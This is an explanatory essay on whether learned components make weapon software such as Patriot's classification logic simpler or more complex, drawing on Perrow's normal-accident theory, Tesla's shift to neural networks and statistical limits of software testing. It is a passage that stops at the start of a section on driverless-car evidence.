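# Do Learned Components Make Weapon Software Simpler or More Complex?

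## Rules, trained functions and what Perrow meant by complexity

Computer-controlled weapons use software to identify what a sensor has detected and, in some operating modes, to choose the response. Engineers have long written this software as a rule set, a group of explicit conditions and thresholds that turn sensor readings into a classification or an action. They can instead use machine learning to produce a trained function, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that a training program has fitted to data. Whether switching to trained functions makes weapon software simpler or more complex depends partly on what "complex" means. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the word a particular meaning in *Normal Accidents* (1984; new edition 1999), a book on high-risk technologies.

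The Patriot, a U.S. Army surface-to-air missile system, is an example of the older method. The Army fielded it in January 1984 with a mode that lets the computer fire without a human order. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

### From radar return to launch

An engagement starts when the radar sends out a signal and an object reflects some of it back. One echo provides little information, so software links successive echoes that seem to come from the same object and stores the result as a track, which is a record of one presumed object's position, speed and path over time. The object is presumed because the software has only inferred that the echoes belong together. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a track that came from electromagnetic interference when there was no missile. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot system, on and off,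 for more than 35 years.

Next the software classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. Patriot does this largely from how the object moves. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the data the system analyses.

Identification determines who the object belongs to. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange in which the battery sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) mentions five modes of IFF, including an unencrypted Mode 1 and an encrypted Mode 4. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with faulty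 equipment wouldn't reply either. Classification and identification also overlap in practice. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot treated a missing reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

The next step is the decision to engage, and software handles much of that too. The U.S. Army's field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes programs that evaluate every track, determine which targets are hostile and threatening, and rank them in the order the battery should engage them. Humans decide in advance what the battery is allowed to fire at. It may fire only at targets identified as hostile under "weapons tight", but at anything not positively identified as a friend under "weapons free".

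Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator stops it. Three soldiers usually staff the control station. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, report that the tactical control officer typically makes the decision with support from an assistant, but that automation can leave the operator with nothing to do except break off an engagement. The time for that may be short, as in one of the 2003 shootdowns, when the crew had about a minute.

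At launch the computer selects a launcher, sends it the launch command and the missile's first turn, and then guides the missile through the radar. An operator can still destroy the missile in flight by pressing "hold fire". By then software has made a judgement at every step since the first radar echo, and in automatic mode it proceeds from that echo to launch without any human order.

A trained function could in principle take over any of these steps. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, a study of how naval forces defend themselves, examines possible uses of AI at each step, from finding a target to assessing the result of an attack. The difference between rules and trained functions is easiest to see in classification.

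### One task done twice

Suppose an engineer writes a test for "anti-radiation missile" using four readings: speed, angle of descent, heading and IFF reply. A rule set might look like this, with invented numbers.

1. If the object has given a valid IFF reply, class it as a friend and stop.
2. If its speed is below 250 metres per second, class it as "other" and stop.
3. If it is descending at less than 10 degrees, class it as "other" and stop.
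4. If its heading misses the radar by more than 5 degrees, class it as "other" and stop.
5. In all remaining cases, class it as an anti-radiation missile.

For the trained function, the engineer starts with recorded or simulated tracks instead of writing such conditions. Each track comes with the four readings and the correct label. The simplest kind of function multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum z into a score p between 0 and 1 by the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A score near 1 means "almost certainly an anti-radiation missile".

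Training finds the weights. For each labelled track the training program computes p and then a penalty, which is −log p if the track really was an anti-radiation missile and −log(1 − p) if it was not. A confident wrong answer therefore costs a great deal. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this until the average stops falling. Suppose it ends with

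z = −6 + 0.015s + 0.2d − 0.2h − 6r,

where s is speed in metres per second, d the angle of descent in degrees, h the number of degrees by which the heading misses the radar, and r is 1 for a valid IFF reply and 0 for none. Four tracks show how the two methods compare.

| Track | Speed (m/s) | Descent | Heading error | IFF reply | Rule set | Score p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 12° | 3° | none | anti-radiation missile | 0.57 |
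| B | 300 | 9° | 3° | none | other | 0.43 |
| C | 600 | 5° | 3° | none | other | 0.97 |
| D | 800 | 40° | 1° | valid | friend | over 0.99 |

Tracks A and B differ by three degrees of descent, but the rule set puts them in different classes. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and he blames a black-and-white logic with little capacity for cases in between. The scores of 0.57 and 0.43 show that both tracks are doubtful, but the software must still treat each track as a missile or not, and a cut-off at 0.5 separates A from B as sharply as rule 3 does.

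Track C shows that the rule set and the formula use different logic. The rule set requires every condition to hold, so a shallow descent is enough to rule out a missile. The formula adds evidence together, so the track's high speed makes up for its shallow descent.

Track D is more worrying. Under the rule set, a valid reply decides the classification regardless of the other readings, but in the formula the reply is only one term in a sum, and extreme speed and a steep dive outweigh it. If none of the labelled tracks combined a valid reply with readings like these, training would not have corrected the error.

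An engineer can still find that error by reading the formula when it has only five weights. A neural network chains many such sums, with a simple non-linear step after each. Even a small network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 369 adjustable numbers, and none of them alone sets a limit on the angle of descent.

An engineer can read a rule set line by line, and when a track comes out wrong, a log can show which rule fired. Raising the limit in rule 3 from 10 to 15 degrees changes the result only for tracks that descend at angles between those two figures and pass the other tests. With a trained function, the engineer writes the training program, chooses the readings and the size of the network and, above all, assembles the labelled tracks. After training, the engineer mostly has a count of errors to read, taken from tracks kept out of the training. To change how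 the function treats shallow descents, the engineer adds or relabels examples and trains it again. Retraining may change every weight, so tracks with steep descents can change class as well.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow came to the subject through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He was concerned with whole systems, meaning equipment, procedures, operators and surroundings together, and he described them along two dimensions.

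Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. A failure in the middle of the assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. The chemical plant uses waste heat from one part of the process to warm another, so a fault can cause trouble in a seemingly unrelated place.

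Tight coupling means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items", a definition *when accidents are normal* quotes from Perrow. A disturbance in one part therefore spreads before anyone can step in. Complexity and tight coupling need not occur together. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can understand how it fails. A university has many unexpected interactions but plenty of slack, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one.

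Where both properties are present, Perrow expected system accidents, which he also called normal accidents. A system accident comes from the unexpected interaction of several failures rather than the failure of one part. Three Mile Island was his model case. Four things went wrong there, three of which had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

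Perrow used "normal" to describe an accident that arises from the structure of the system, not one that happens often. He thought system accidents were rare and ordinary component failures far more common. He also applied the term strictly. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) excludes both Chernobyl and Fukushima, because a normal accident happens when everyone has tried hard to play safe, and at Fukushima the company had ignored warnings.

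The definition needs amending to fit software well because, as *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out, accidents can also arise when every component is working but the components interact unsafely. Code does not wear out as a valve does, so many software accidents are likely to have this form. In the invented example above, a friendly jet with a failed IFF set, descending towards an airfield just behind the radar, can pass all the tests for an anti-radiation missile even though every line of the rule set works as written.

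Complexity in Perrow's sense is different from size. A program of 100 parts in which each part passes its result only to the next has 99 connections. If all 100 parts can read and alter the same area of memory, any of 4,950 pairs may affect each other, though the number of parts is the same. Complexity is also different from difficulty. A routine that predicts where a missile will meet its target may take a specialist months to write and still exchange data with the rest of the program at only one point. Perrow was not always careful with the word. In the 2012 essay he described a network of self-contained modules as "equally complex" to a tightly integrated design, while arguing that the modules were safer because failures in one would not cascade into the others.

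### Three meanings of "complex software"

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, complain that Perrow gave only vague definitions, and note that engineers distinguish interactive, structural and dynamic complexity, among other kinds. When people call software complex, they may mean that it has a lot of code, that its behaviour is hard to predict, or that its parts interact in many unplanned ways.

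A program can be complex in one of these ways and not in the others. A table of postage rates for every pair of countries is thousands of lines long, but its output is easy to predict. The network with 369 adjustable numbers needs perhaps a dozen lines of arithmetic, yet an engineer could not tell from those numbers how it will class an unfamiliar track. Its connections to the rest of the system are still simple, because it takes in four readings and produces one score. Patriot's weapons control computer, as the U.S. Army manual describes it, had only 512K of main memory, which is tiny by present standards, but its programs ran radar search, tracking, IFF, threat evaluation and missile guidance, with the results of one function feeding the next. Replacing rules with a trained function may therefore reduce the amount of code in a weapon without making its behaviour easier to predict or its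 parts less interdependent.

The three main positions on trained functions in weapons tend to rest on different meanings of "complexity". Supporters hold that a single function fitted to data can replace many tangled rules and so make the software simpler. Critics answer that engineers can check such a function mainly by testing it on samples, which cannot bound failures that occur only under a rare combination of conditions. Perrow's claim, applied to weapon software, is that complexity belongs to the structure of the whole system, so the method used inside one component cannot settle whether the software is simpler or more complex.

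## The case that one trained function is simpler than many rules

Supporters of trained functions argue that using one in place of many rules eliminates the interactions between those rules. Engineers repair a rule set by adding exceptions, and each new rule can interact with the ones already there. A trained function keeps the same simple structure however many cases it covers. It needs a fixed amount of time and memory to run, and engineers correct it with new data instead of another exception.

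### How exceptions pile up

The invented rule set can class a friendly jet as an anti-radiation missile if the jet's IFF set fails on the way into an airfield behind the radar. An engineer could fix this by adding a rule that classes any track inside the airfield's approach corridor as "other" and skips the remaining rules. Putting this rule before the IFF rule would make the software ignore valid replies from friendly aircraft that are landing. Putting it straight after the IFF rule would protect the jet, but would also class an enemy missile flying down the corridor as "other".

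Suppose the engineer notices this and adds an exception to the exception, so that the corridor rule does not apply above 500 metres per second. Months later, two aircraft approach the airfield close together. The tracking software mixes up their echoes, and one aircraft briefly appears to be flying at 600 metres per second. If its IFF set has also failed, the rule set again classes a friendly jet as a missile.

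Each patch correctly handled the case that prompted it. The new error occurs only when a failed IFF set, a tracking mistake and the speed exception coincide, so an engineer who reviewed the speed exception alone would probably find nothing wrong with it. Outsiders can't easily judge how much real weapon software has grown this way, because armed forces publish little of it.

### Counting the combinations

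Supporters worry about large rule sets because the number of possible combinations of conditions grows quickly. Rules that test 20 yes-or-no conditions can face 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. The conditions also form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 / 6).

| Yes-or-no conditions | Pairs | Triples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
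| 21 | 210 | 1,330 | 2,097,152 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion |

Writing a twenty-first condition may take an afternoon, but it doubles the number of combinations. A computer running 1,000 cases a second could get through all the combinations of 20 conditions, about a million, in under 20 minutes. But a specialist who spent one minute deciding the right answer for each would need more than eight years of full-time work.

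These figures are upper limits, and many rule sets stay far below them. Some combinations cannot occur, since no object flies both below 250 and above 500 metres per second. If a program checks 20 single-condition rules in order and stops at the first whose condition holds, it has only 21 possible paths. The number of paths climbs towards a million when rules cancel one another, as the speed exception cancels the corridor rule, or change values that other rules read.

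The count is also the number of situations the software may encounter, whatever method the engineer uses. A neural network with 20 yes-or-no inputs can receive the same 1,048,576 combinations. The supporters' point must therefore be that nobody has to write or maintain separate instructions for them.

### Karpathy's "Software 2.0"

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, made the general argument for replacing hand-written code in his essay *Software 2.0* (2017). His main reason was that, for many problems, people can collect examples of the right behaviour far more easily than they can write a program that produces it. He therefore treats the data set as the real source code, and compares training to compiling a programmer's text into a program that runs. Karpathy bases none of this on the way rules accumulate.

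He lists several advantages, and the most relevant to simplicity is uniformity. A typical network does almost nothing except multiply tables of numbers and set negative results to zero. Engineers have to get only those few operations right, whereas a conventional program uses a much larger and more varied set of instructions.

The running time and memory of a trained network are therefore fixed. The small network described earlier, with four inputs and 369 adjustable numbers, performs 336 multiplications for every track, whether the track is a missile or an airliner. At four bytes per number, it takes up about 1.5 kilobytes. Adding the approach corridor as a fifth input brings it to 385 numbers and 352 multiplications, still the same for every track. The running time of a large hand-written program depends on the path it takes through the code, and an error in a loop may keep it from finishing.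 A fixed running time matters in a weapon whose computer has to run radar search, tracking and guidance together, because a late answer may be useless.

Karpathy argues that uniformity makes it easier to guarantee correctness and performance, but these guarantees mostly concern the arithmetic. An engineer can show that a network multiplies correctly and finishes on time without showing that a track it scores at 0.97 is a missile.

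Engineers also correct the network differently, by retraining it on new examples. For the airfield problem, they would collect tracks of landing aircraft, some with a working IFF set and some without, and nobody would need to decide which rule overrides which. As before, the drawback is that unrelated tracks may change class.

One advantage Karpathy gives is that engineers can join two separately trained networks and train them as a whole, so that each adapts to the other. This is harder to count as simplicity because, although the combination may perform better, its parts then depend on each other more closely, and Perrow associated that kind of dependence with complexity.

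Karpathy also conceded several drawbacks. Engineers end up with large networks that work well for reasons they cannot easily explain, and in many fields they will have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Networks can "silently fail", for instance by taking on biases in their training data. They are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to produce a wrong answer. Such inputs may be rare in a photo application, but a weapon's enemy has a strong incentive to look for them.

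He expected trained software to spread wherever the algorithm is hard to design by hand and repeated evaluation is "possible and cheap". Air defence fits the first condition better than the second. A company can check an image classifier against millions of labelled photographs, but real missile attacks are rare and live firings are expensive, so engineers must rely heavily on simulation.

### Tesla drops 300,000 lines of code

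Tesla acted on this argument with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, software that steers the car while a human driver supervises. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, live-streamed a drive with version 12 in August 2023. He said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that" (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). Version 11 contained explicit code for roundabouts. Version 12 had no line telling the car to slow for a speed bump or stop at a stop sign. Tesla had instead trained it on video from its customers' cars.

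The stop signs show what correcting with data involves. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a complete stop, so a thousand ordinary recordings would contain about five good examples. According to Musk, regulators insisted that the car obey the sign, so Tesla had to train that behaviour deliberately. A programmer could have written a single condition requiring speed to reach zero before the line. During the demonstration the car still rolled past one stop sign, and Musk had to intervene when it nearly ran a red light.

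In remarks quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Elluswamy later explained that Tesla had once preferred explicit, modular code "because it was so much easier to debug", but changed its approach because human values were very difficult to write down. One of his examples, which Teslarati reported, is a puddle in the road when the oncoming lane is empty. A rule about avoiding water and a rule about staying in lane would conflict, and the sensible choice depends on the size of the puddle, the view ahead and much else. This is probably the best argument for a trained function, since the engineer would otherwise have to write a long series of exceptions to both rules. The blog post *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces Elluswamy's list of reasons, which also includes uniform computation with a predictable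 delay, much as Karpathy had argued.

The replacement took longer than Musk's demonstration suggested. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, reports that Tesla moved city driving to a neural network during 2024 but kept hand-written rules for highways until the end of that September. Data from drivers then showed 724 highway miles per critical intervention on version 13.2, against 85 across builds of version 12.5. In cities the figure rose only from 21 to 40. Some of the earlier builds still used rules on highways, so the highway gain may reflect the switch to a trained function, but the data come from volunteers, and version 13.2 ran only on cars with newer computers. The figures also measure how well the software drives, not how simple it is.

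Tesla has kept enlarging the network. In April 2026 Musk called the coming version 15 "the large model", and Teslarati said it would have ten times as many parameters, or adjustable numbers. Version 15 reached early users in November 2026. Tesla says that critical interventions have fallen 25-fold, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has not given the starting figure.

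Nedelea also describes a Bike Rack Mode, which lets the car drive itself with a rack on the tow hitch but switches off automatic parking, remote summoning and reversing warnings. However it is coded, this mode is a special case, which suggests that trained functions accumulate special cases as sets of rules do, at least where they interact with the rest of the car.

The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also opened an inquiry into Tesla's driving software in October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists about 2.88 million cars and violations that include running red lights. According to Electrek, by March 2026 that inquiry covered 58 incidents, and a second inquiry covered nine in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the poor-visibility crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the software did not detect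 common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. This resembles the silent failure that Karpathy described. In July 2026 NHTSA was still requesting information from Tesla. The traffic inquiry includes cars with the older "beta" software, so its total cannot be used to compare how often rules and networks broke the law.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has also moved away from hand-written rules but has kept separate modules. One network locates objects quickly, another interprets the scene as a whole, and a third chooses what the car should do. Waymo trains all three together. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single network is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. With modules, engineers can check whether the first network found every object in a scene before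 judging whether the car acted well. A developer can therefore give up rules without giving up modules, and piled-up exceptions are a reason only to give up the rules.

### From cars to weapons

Karpathy wrote about software in general and Elluswamy about cars, so applying the argument to weapons takes a further step. Defence research on AI can have quite different aims. Burns, Collier and colleagues (2021) wanted to help sailors make better decisions under time pressure. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions*, a report for the Naval Postgraduate School, they divide the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to assessing the attack, into 28 functions and look for a suitable AI method for each. Their approach would keep these functions separate, whereas Tesla tried to merge perception and planning into one.

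The F-35 fighter shows the weakness that supporters of learned components see in hand-made software. It still recognises enemy radars with a threat library, a stored collection of radio signatures, according to Trevithick's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (2026). The library fell short in 2022, when twelve F-35s deployed to Germany and helped map air defences in eastern Europe around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Their wing commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, recalled in Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023) that intelligence reports and his own knowledge both pointed to an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system, but the jet did not identify it. He thought the SA-20 was potentially operating in a war reserve mode, a way of transmitting that a military holds back in peacetime so that opponents cannot record it. After personnel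 updated the data and loaded it back into the jet, NATO aircraft could identify the system.

This is a good example of brittleness, but it gives less support to the rest of the argument. The library probably failed because it lacked an entry, which requires no interaction between rules. The repair added data, so engineers can correct hand-made software with data too. The jet also flagged the object as something it could not identify, which gave people a reason to investigate. A simple trained classifier may not do this. The formula for anti-radiation missiles returns a score for any four readings, even ones unlike its training data, so engineers would have to add a separate check to flag unfamiliar objects. Training on known signals also would not guarantee that a network could recognise a mode designed to look unfamiliar. Retraining can be quick, though. In a recent flight trial, engineers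 taught a model a new type of emitter within minutes.

Patriot's rules had a different weakness. Hawley took part in development studies from the late 1970s until the Army fielded the system, and this early work suggested that its engagement algorithms were too brittle to run in automatic mode against aircraft and other conventional air threats. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies that high, but Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

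Hawley's account is evidence against rigid rules, but it does not show that a trained function would have worked better. Engineers who trained a network on Safeguard's targets and then used it in Patriot would have repeated the mistake, because the training data would have contained few of the aircraft that caused the difficulty. Hawley assigns doubtful cases to human operators, provided they have the time and expertise to handle them.

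### Why fewer lines of code proves little

Having less code is the weakest of the three senses in which software can be simple. Musk's figure of 300,000 lines leaves out the weights and the training data, although Karpathy describes the data set as the source code. Tesla could make its network ten times larger without adding a line of C++.

Deleting code still has some value. Reviewers have less to read, new engineers have less to learn, and there are fewer places for a typing mistake. These savings could be considerable in a weapon that stays in service for decades. But the team also has to maintain the data. Karpathy expected software teams to split in two, with one group editing and extending the data sets while a smaller group looked after the training code. For a weapon, the first group would have to decide which tracks to include, who labels them and how to settle disagreements between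 specialists over a label.

The leading supporters of using one trained function largely concede that it is not simpler than many rules if "simple" means that engineers can predict what the software will do. Karpathy accepted that large networks are hard to explain, and Elluswamy said that Tesla's older code was easier to debug.

The argument is strongest if "simple" means that fewer parts can interact in unplanned ways. Once the rules are gone, a speed exception can no longer cancel a corridor rule. But the trained function still combines speed, position and IFF reply into one score, and it still gets the speed from the same tracking software. When that software mixes up the echoes of two landing aircraft, the false reading of 600 metres per second reaches the network just as it reached the rules. Whether the network then classes the jet correctly depends largely on whether its training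 tracks included such mistakes.

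## The case that testing on samples cannot bound rare interactions

Engineers cannot tell from a network's weights how it will classify two landing aircraft whose echoes the tracking software has mixed up, so they have to test it on examples. Critics of trained functions say no realistic number of examples is enough. Their argument starts from simple statistics that apply to any component, trained or handwritten.

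### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a classifier gets each friendly aircraft wrong with an unknown probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take a great deal of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, so a clean run rules out every value of p for which

(1 − p)^n < 0.05.

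Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) < ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so a clean run rules out values of p above about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the classifier fails less than once in 100 cases, and after 3,000, less than once in 1,000. The bound is the same even if the classifier is perfect, because one that fails slightly less often than 3/n could also pass all n tests. One failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

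The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that someone knows the right answer to each. It also assumes that the tests match the operational profile, which is how often different inputs and conditions occur in real use. Finally, it assumes that the software does not change, so testing has to start again after retraining. An engineer who changes one limit in a rule, by contrast, can at least argue that earlier tests still count for tracks the change does not affect.

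Suppose missile batteries make 2 million observations of friendly aircraft during a war. Patriot's exposure in Iraq in 2003 was probably of that order. An army that will accept one expected misclassification needs p to be no more than 1 in 2 million. Setting 3/n equal to that limit gives n = 6 million representative tests without a failure.

Even if the expected number of misclassifications in the whole war is only one, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. To cut that chance to 10%, the army would need a failure probability of about 1 in 19 million, and about 57 million tests without a failure to support it.

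Finding 6 million test cases that are independent and resemble the war is much harder than running them, which would take 100 minutes on a simulator that runs 1,000 cases a second. A radar may update a track hundreds of times as an aircraft crosses its area, but all those readings come from the same aircraft with the same IFF set, so they are worth closer to one test than to hundreds.

### Three rare conditions at once

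In the airfield example, the rule set shot at a friendly jet only when a failed IFF set, a tracking mistake and the speed exception coincided. If three such conditions are independent and each occurs in one of 1,000 cases, all three coincide in one case in a billion.

| Conditions present together | Frequency | Expected appearances in 6 million tests |
|---|---|---|
| One particular condition | 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 |
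| Two particular conditions | 1 in 1 million | 6 |
| Three particular conditions | 1 in 1 billion | 0.006 |

There is a 99.4% chance that none of the 6 million tests would include the triple. A tester would need about 3 billion tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

This triple alone should not worry the army much, since it has only about a 1 in 500 chance of occurring during 2 million observations. But 20 conditions form 1,140 triples, which together would occur about twice in the war and about seven times in the 6 million tests. If most of them caused misclassifications, testers would probably see it. The 3/n bound therefore covers rare combinations as a group, as long as they are as rare in war as in the tests, and the critics' claim is too strong in this respect.

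The weak point is the assumption that the three conditions are independent. Suppose enemy jamming blocks IFF replies in one case in 1,000. When it does, it has an even chance of corrupting the track, and a separate even chance of pushing the aircraft into an unusual approach. All three conditions then coincide once in 4,000 cases, or 500 times in the war. A simulator that generated the conditions independently would still produce them together only once in a billion cases.

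### Limits that predate neural networks

The best-known versions of this argument date from 1993 and concern conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. That is one failure in about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

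They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the early results, because the bugs that remain in a program tend to cause failures less often as programmers remove the others. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

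The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to have trouble with the same parts of a problem. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Longer testing might not reveal this correlation, because joint failures that happen once in 10 million hours would probably not appear in a century of tests.

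Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also in 1993. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior opinion and updates it with evidence. If an assessor begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will be the same, unless the assessor had good reason for confidence before the test began.

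These results may be too pessimistic for some weapon software. A flight control program handles about ten inputs a second, which gives it 36,000 chances to fail every hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. They excluded such systems as too slow to count as real-time, and warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. An air-defence battery lies in between, because its radar works continuously but it rarely has to decide whether to fire.

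The number of uses over a system's whole life matters just as much. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, used perhaps 60 times in 30 years, with a critical system on a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights. The shutdown system has a 94% chance of never failing even if it fails once in 1,000 uses. The airliner system has only a 70% chance of never failing, even if it fails once in 10 million flights. A missile battery rarely engages real missiles, so in that task it resembles the shutdown system. It is closer to the airliner in recognising friendly aircraft, which it has to do more often.

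### What engineers can learn by reading the rules

Butler and Finelli were writing about hand-written programs, so their argument counts against rule sets too. To prefer rules on these grounds, critics must also assume that engineers can inspect and analyse rules to learn things about them that testing cannot show.

People can check a small rule set by reading it. Anyone who reads the first invented rule can see that a valid IFF reply protects an aircraft at every speed, heading and angle of descent. Track D showed that the trained formula lacked this property, but a tester would have found the error only by trying a friendly aircraft in a fast, steep dive. Reading the weights of a larger network would not reveal such an error, although formal verification can sometimes prove that a network has such a property.

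Engineers can also measure a hand-written program's structural coverage, the share of its statements, branches or conditions that a set of tests has exercised. A branch that no test has reached is an obvious place to look for faults. A simple network has almost no branches, and a single track may exercise nearly all of its code, so full coverage is weak evidence of how it will handle other tracks.

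Bertolino and Strigini explain why inspection could be worth more than any amount of testing. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, the chance of a dangerous failure is at most 10%, however long the program stays in service. A bound on the failure rate gives no such lasting assurance, because even a small chance of failure on each use adds up over enough uses.

They considered this degree of confidence plausible in two situations. In the first, the program is extremely simple, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and engineers have checked it thoroughly. In the second, the claim covers only a specific kind of failure that engineers have ruled out by proof or an equally rigorous check. They thought large programs, such as telephone switching software, had a negligible chance of being perfect. Strict development does not guarantee perfection.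 The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket was strictly developed, but it had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission.

The five invented rules would qualify as extremely simple, but Patriot's software probably would not, because it has many linked functions. Reading the code also shows only whether it does what its author intended. A reviewer would have had to think of a friendly jet with a failed IFF set to see that the invented rules endangered it.

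A more modest version of the premise is that rules make failures easier to trace. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns on AI policy, argued that engineers could trace the failures of older systems such as Patriot because their explicit code always gave the same output for the same input. Most trained classifiers also give the same output for the same input, so engineers can replay their failures too, though the causes are harder to trace and correct. Easier tracing is a good reason to prefer rules, but it helps only after something has gone wrong.

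### When war differs from the tests

Testers of a weapon do not know its operational profile in advance. Even 30 successful live firings would support an upper bound of only about 10% on the failure rate. A simulator contains only the conditions that its designers thought of or measured.

A 2021 Air Force test shows how badly a change of conditions could affect image recognition at the time. An experimental program had learned from one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's statement that the program was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence in its answers was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Thousands of successful tests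 with the first sensor would have produced a low 3/n bound on the failure rate, but that bound would not have applied to the second sensor.

The system is now old, and its accuracy is weak evidence about current models, but matching training data to a new theatre has remained difficult. ARI reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analysing drone and satellite imagery, had trained its image recognition on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and that it was of little use in Ukraine at the start of the 2022 invasion until the developers added satellite images of the country.

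Conditions can also vary within a single set of tests. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a network that detects people in road scenes. It found 65% of nearly 25,000 people, and the large sample made that figure look very precise. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 out of 22. With so few cases, the true rate in those conditions could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. If half of all encounters happened in such fog, the overall detection rate would fall to roughly 45% without any change to the network.

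In war, the enemy also chooses many of the inputs. A combination that occurs once in a billion peacetime cases may occur every time if an enemy discovers that it works. ARI mentions a well-known demonstration in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made a network classify it as a speed limit sign. Rule sets have the same problem. An enemy who learned of the 10-degree limit in the invented rules could fly every missile in at 9 degrees, and the software would classify each one as "other".

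Commanders can narrow the operational profile by limiting what they use the software for. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an official named Cropsey argues that people can check an AI system's results if its task is narrow enough that they know roughly what to expect. But a Patriot crew may not have time to check.

### Evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars offer far more test data than weapons do, so they show what sampling can achieve under good conditions. Developers prefer running chosen difficult scenarios in simulators or on test tracks to letting the cars drive and counting the crashes. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) found that neither approach is always better in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*.

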